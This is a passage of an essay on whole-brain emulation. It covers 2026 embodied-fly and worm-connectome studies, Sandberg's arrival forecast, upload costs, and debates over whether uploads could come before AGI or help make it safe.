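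Money helps most with mapping, though the sums grow quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons, over as much as 17 years. Its author once found brain emulation absurd because of such figures, but became more hopeful after a year of research, citing three recent breakthroughs in mapping. The fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and a human has about 700,000 times as many as the fly.

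### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected his brain model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, chief executive Michael Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but didn't explain what the percentage measured. He did say that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned its body.

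Two days later Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes a simulated fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes information between brain and body. The team picked a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and used them to control things like turning and forward speed. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, turned these commands into steps, so the brain didn't move the legs directly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The fly also has a visual system, but its activity was "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected behaviour.

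By the roadmap's definitions, this isn't an upload. It can't show what its original had learned, and it is closer to the milestone Sandberg and Bostrom call an organism simulation, which combines neural control, a body and an environment using general data about a species. They said this would not be a true emulation. Shiu conceded that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation research, responded to the publicity by calling for agreed success criteria.

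### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, raised a more serious objection in the same article. He thought any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tried something close to that in *The digital sphinx*, which eLife published with reviews in August.

The researchers took a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons and sent it signals from 148 sensors in a simulated fly's body, assigning them at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They kept the worm network's connections fixed and trained a second artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. They trained it with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a reward, in this case for matching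 the joint movements of real flies.

The result walked very realistically, but it makes no biological sense, since worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can match behaviour without matching the biology. The trained network had done all the learning, and the worm's connectome had only supplied it with sufficiently varied activity. This is the same problem that Kaufman called "kind of cheating" in the Hiroshima worm, but with a much more capable learning algorithm.

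Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they didn't test one, and a reviewer asked them to. The peer reviews of *The digital sphinx* also raise the possibility that its approach works mainly for rhythmic behaviour. A crawling worm already produces rhythms, and it might be much harder to train its connectome to navigate by sight. The study also didn't reproduce Eon's method, which Eon had not published in enough detail to copy. The study does show that a video of a walking fly is very weak evidence that Eon's brain model contributes anything, but it doesn't prove that the model contributes nothing.

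Training a connectome can make sense if the aim is a good controller. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a network with the fly's wiring learned to move a simulated fly from less experience than the alternatives they tried. This suggests that the wiring is useful, but not that the trained network works like the fly's brain.

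### Running the wiring without training

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, included the control that the sphinx study lacked. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord map, kept Shiu's parameters, and did not train it. Flies with simulated bodies reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached 18%.

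That is much better evidence than realistic walking, but the wiring contributes less than the percentages suggest. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The network supplies a number that sets whether the fly turns towards the odour or away, and how strongly. In one arena with three sources, the shuffled fly reached an average of 0.10. When Minnick and colleagues fixed that number by hand at about its normal value, the same shuffled fly reached 2.55. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

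They also tested 15 pathways outside the body, each with a known role in real flies, and seven met all their criteria. Some of the others failed for reasons also seen in the worm. For instance, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate its motor neuron until the researchers manually added an electrical connection missing from the map.

Minnick and colleagues' work on learning is the most relevant to uploading. When a fly learns to associate an odour with punishment, certain synapses in a brain region called the mushroom body weaken. The researchers added that rule to the model, along with an artificial punishment signal. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. About two thirds of the relevant cells were firing even without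 an odour. The model learned the association properly only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to match the sparser activity of real flies.

So a fly model can now learn something at one kind of synapse, where biologists already knew the learning rule, after the model was corrected using recordings from living animals. An upload would also need whatever the original fly had learned before the scan, and none of these studies tests for that.

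## Whether uploads could precede AGI or help to align it

De novo AGI, meaning general AI built by engineering and training instead of by copying a brain, now looks much closer than an uploaded human. When Kaufman reviewed the worm projects in 2011, he reported Robin Hanson's view that emulation was the most likely route to AI. On that view, slow progress with the worm would have been a reason to expect AI later.

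In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI, which was that it had a clear goal, while AI researchers had no metric for how far they were from success. They still warned that AI might overtake emulation. By 2026 emulation's goal looked less clear in practice, since Carboncopies was still asking for agreed success criteria after Eon Systems announced its uploaded fly.

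### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated arrival dates by generating 100,000 random futures. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements does:

arrival = max(hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

For hardware, Sandberg drew a random level of detail, centred on the electrophysiological models that the roadmap's workshop had favoured, and a random budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The hardware date is the year when that budget buys enough computing, assuming the price of computing eventually levels off. Serious scanning research starts at a random point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience starts at the same time but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg found this part the hardest to estimate.

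Earlier versions of the paper used older data on computing prices, and Sandberg kept those results in an appendix.

| | Newer data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Futures where hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
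| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |

The medians leave out the futures in which emulation never arrives. With those included, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and on the older data the chance by 2059 is about 25%. The older data give earlier dates but much worse odds of emulation ever arriving. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% chance that emulation never arrives seriously as a bound, and described the whole model as little more than a combination of his own guesses. The model also assumes that there is a way to turn a scan into a working emulation.

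The worm is evidence about one of those guesses, the 35% share for neuroscience. The hardware for emulating it and most of its scan were ready by the 1990s, but the neuroscience still isn't. If human brains go the same way, that share is too low and the dates in the table are too early. The breakthrough in neuroscience could then come with little warning, a possibility also raised in the roadmap, and by that time computers might be cheap enough to run very many emulations at once.

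In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder expected AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Even the 20-year date, 2046, is earlier than the first quartile of Sandberg's main run.

It isn't certain whether emulation or AGI would come first, because an optimistic date for emulation can come close to a pessimistic one for AGI. Max Schons, who led the writing of the Asimov Press article on brain emulation, suggested the late 2040s for a first human emulation. But that estimate assumes someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons allowed for a further 20 to 50 years.

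### Whether AI could bring emulation forward

Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and to enable sophisticated simulations of neural circuits. The clearest gain is in proofreading, which means correcting errors in the software's tracing of neurons. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron on this. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

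That last calculation comes from djbinder, who expects AGI to remove the proofreading bottleneck, leaving only physical work. Researchers would have to grow neurons in dishes to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change. This would take 3 to 12 months because each batch needs one to three months to mature. Scanning and testing at least one mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and the human scan 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. djbinder considers about six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic.

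An AI that could run this programme would be AGI or close to it, so AI-driven neuroscience seems more likely to shorten the gap between AGI and emulation than to make emulation come first. Schons was sceptical that AI would even speed up the work greatly before AGI, since a delay in any one of dozens of laboratory steps can hold up the rest.

### Uploaded people as safety researchers

The most ambitious alignment proposal is to create uploads before AGI and let them make AI safer. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests several ways this could work. Developers could consult digital people more cheaply than biological ones, so they could involve human judgement at more stages of building an AI. Digital people would share some of AI's advantages, such as thinking quickly and in parallel, which would leave humanity less outmatched. They would also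 reduce the commercial demand for AI. Finally, they would have a reason to want large computers well policed, because criminals could enslave them on private servers.

All this requires emulations of particular people that can keep learning and stay sane for months or years. The worm research weakens this proposal more than the others, because nobody has yet transferred what an individual worm has learned into a model. The post attributes the slow progress on digital worms at least partly to a lack of funding and effort, as Dalrymple did. That may be right about the worm, but it doesn't provide the learning rules a human upload would need.

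djbinder considers those rules the critical uncertainty. Most existing models keep their synapses fixed, which might give plausible behaviour for seconds or minutes. To go further, a modeller needs to know how synapses change over hours and days, and the high-resolution methods destroy the tissue, so they can't follow one synapse over time. Small chemical changes have large effects here. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories. An upload with slightly wrong rules might be recognisably the same person but behave like someone on a drug they can't stop taking, and djbinder thinks it could end up "effectively drunk or insane".

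An upload would also be expensive to run. djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, mostly to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory, and would run at most about five times as fast as a person. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 processors would cost $40,000 an hour. An hour of the upload's work would then cost $8,000 at top speed, which is 40 times the hourly rate djbinder assumes for a senior knowledge worker, and 200 times that rate at human speed.

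This contradicts the claim that digital people would be cheap to consult, at least at 2026 prices. If neuroscience took several more decades while computing got cheaper, the claim could become true, as in some of Sandberg's late-breakthrough futures. But it would probably be too late to help with the first AGI. (djbinder wrote the post while working with Anthropic's Claude, and the appendices that hold most of the cost calculations are mostly Claude's work. They are rough estimates, though the main conclusion would survive a fairly large error.)

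djbinder also doubts that an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can see more of a language model's internal state and will have tested it far more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post had raised a similar worry, saying that emulation errors and an unfamiliar environment could make uploads less trustworthy than biological people. The post's author replied that they would still come much closer to human values than an AI would by default. That reply is reasonable for a faithful upload, but it assumes the fidelity that is in doubt.

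Another version of the proposal would make an upload more intelligent, so that the resulting superintelligence began as a human. djbinder objects that if a common drug can change someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could change it far more. The plan would also require everyone to hold back on de novo AI that was already better than uploads and easier to improve.

### Byrnes's case against copying without understanding

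Dalrymple did not conclude from the worm that human uploads were hopeless, and he later presented a plan for them at a workshop. Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute joined a dialogue about the plan, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The next day Byrnes (2023) responded with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*.

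Byrnes describes two kinds of upload, which differ in what their source code might look like. In the first, the code is an enormous list of neurons with their measured properties and connections, and nobody knows what any of it is for. In the second, the code resembles a complicated machine-learning program with sensible names such as "value function", and programmers fill in one person's memories and habits from a scan. Byrnes thinks only the second is realistic. Hanson had defended the first, arguing that brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly separate from the rest.

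Byrnes would prefer to be wrong about this, for safety reasons. If people could copy a kind and clever person without understanding the copy, they could run many fast copies and have them work on alignment, but most changes to the code would just break it. An upload that programmers understood would be easier to modify, for instance by adding ten times as many cortical neurons and replacing the person's drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes expects somebody would try such things if the research became public, and that the world would have at most a couple of years with uploads but without other brain-like AGI.

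Most of his examples are mechanisms that a modeller would miss by measuring neurons for only a few seconds. When young animals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother fire in synchronised bursts, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. Researchers took about twenty years to find out how, even though they knew from the start which behaviour they were trying to explain. Animals also learn to avoid a taste if they feel sick hours after eating. Certain neurons keep a chemical trace of the taste for up to eight hours, so an experiment that covered only the previous few seconds would give confusing results.

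The worm is the fifth of the eight examples. Byrnes links to niconiconi's post and says he is fairly unfamiliar with the details, so this example isn't independent evidence. When a commenter relied heavily on the worm, Byrnes answered that Dalrymple knew that work intimately and was still hopeful about human uploads.

A better example for Byrnes's argument is a group of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and other crustaceans. Researchers have its wiring and decades of electrical recordings, which the worm's modellers lacked, but they still can't fully explain how it works, according to a book that Byrnes quotes. He hadn't checked the book's account. Researchers could also reproduce a circuit without being able to explain it, so the example isn't conclusive.

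A commenter who had attended the same workshop proposed avoiding the biology. Researchers would record a mouse in detail with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial network to make a digital mouse behave the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. This wouldn't need the worm's missing parameters, but it would produce a simulation in the roadmap's sense rather than an emulation. The fly that walked with a worm's connectome shows that such training can match behaviour even when the biology is wrong. This is a serious problem for alignment, because the reason to trust an upload is that it works like a person inside.

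### Brain maps as a source of knowledge about human values

Byrnes is much more hopeful about the maps themselves. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into parts that run large learning algorithms, such as the cortex, and parts that do other things, especially the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second group includes the circuits behind innate drives, and Byrnes thinks human social instincts start there. He wants researchers to understand those circuits first, because otherwise developers may learn to build AGI with the brain's learning algorithms before anyone knows how to give it something like compassion.

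Byrnes argues that connections in the cortex mostly record what an individual has learned and reveal little about how the learning works. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a connectome would show how each is wired. A connectome should therefore help explain human drives while doing little to speed up AGI.

This doesn't require a running emulation, and mapping was the part of the worm project that worked. But the worm suggests that progress would be slow after the map was finished, partly because neurons also signal outside synapses, as the oxytocin neurons in Byrnes's example do. Byrnes accepts that a map isn't enough and that follow-up experiments would be necessary. Those would be harder in people than in worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that single-cell recordings across a human brain will probably never be available.

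The maps may not come soon either. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led work on the fly connectome replied that a mouse connectome would take roughly a decade, optimistically, and primate ones a few decades. Byrnes answered that he had only meant it wasn't impossible. There was still no mouse connectome when djbinder wrote in 2026, so the engineer's estimate looks more accurate.

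Some proposals don't even need a complete model of an animal, so the record of worm emulation has little bearing on them. One commenter suggested studying how mice are capable of empathy, using maps that combine wiring with recorded activity, such as the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with over 500 million synapses and recordings from more than 70,000 neurons. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum post, thought that research towards uploads might first produce fast connections between brains and computers, which could themselves help with alignment. The post's author replied that anyone who wanted those connections should work on them directly.

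### The neuromorphic objection

Efforts to copy a brain might help someone build an AI that only borrows from it. The roadmap listed such neuromorphic AI among emulation's benefits, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats it as the main reason not to do the research. It argues that a full human emulation would be very useful, but researchers can only get there through many partial successes, such as an accurate model of how one kind of neuron learns. AI developers could use each one without waiting for the rest. On this view, research that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and it would most likely stop somewhere in that range.

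The author compares this with alignment research, which in their view has sped up AI without working out how to align it. They also respond to the suggestion that machine learning could fill the gaps in an emulation, arguing that the more of the model comes from training for usefulness, the less reason there is to think it has inherited human values.

The fly controller that Jin and colleagues trained is already a small example of the spin-off they describe. But the worm has had a connectome since 1986, and the AI systems that improved so much by 2026 owe little to it. djbinder estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would add about 7% to a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

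0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

as the amount by which the money would bring AGI forward. This estimate relies on past contributions, so it could be badly wrong if brain research produced a discovery that AI developers really needed. djbinder considers that case too, but thinks even a 20% chance per decade of such a discovery is generous.

Another possible reply, which the Effective Altruism Forum poster suggested in the comments, is to keep the research secret. Byrnes thinks such a project could be safe in principle but would be hard to keep secret for long. A comment on the net-harm post mostly agrees with the post but makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics. The exception seems sensible if Byrnes is right that maps reveal drives more readily than they reveal learning algorithms. The objection is much harder to answer for a project that finds the brain's learning rules, because an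 upload needs those rules and an AI developer might need them too.

### What early funding would buy

djbinder's final argument is about money. If AGI arrives first and companies keep improving it, expensive uploads will have no useful part to play. They could matter if governments agreed to a global moratorium on further AGI development and kept it going long enough for somebody to build them. The value of funding emulation now would then come from having uploads ready slightly sooner, before the moratorium collapsed.

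Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and uploads take T months to build. If early funding saves Δ months, the chance that the collapse falls within the time saved is roughly

hΔe^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). djbinder thinks $100 million spent before AGI would save only about 0.3 months, because a later AI would redo most of the work faster. With T = 12, the chance is at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%, and djbinder uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

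Two more guesses follow: a 10% chance that uploads are useful for safety in principle, and a 10% chance that the politics permit a moratorium. If having uploads in time then reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, the total is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

for $100 million. djbinder concludes that this is probably not worth the money, although a $10 million investment might be, because the first few million dollars would save more time per dollar. Seth Herd, a commenter, agreed that emulation was a bad investment for reducing the risk from AGI.

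The formula is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter. Raising both of the 10% figures to 50% would make the result 25 times as large. The C. elegans evidence bears most directly on the first of these figures, since uploads are useful only if they are faithful, and it gives no reason to raise it.

### Whether faster progress would be good at all

In 2021, Josh Jacobson puzzled niconiconi by suggesting that slow progress on emulation might be good. In the same thread, RomanS and Dalrymple debated whether the prospect of ending death outweighed the risk of suffering on a massive scale. This disagreement doesn't depend on AGI. An upload might let someone survive the death of their body, but anyone with a copy of the file could also run it many times and mistreat every copy.

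A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* considered that second possibility decisive and would support peaceful efforts to slow emulation research. The author replied that the post was about when digital minds should arrive, not whether they should, and that the threat of such abuse would lead people to police computing more thoroughly. The author also gave more weight to making AGI safer than to the risk from bad actors. That answer depends on uploads coming first, because if AGI arrives before them, most of the safety benefit is lost but people could still abuse the uploads.
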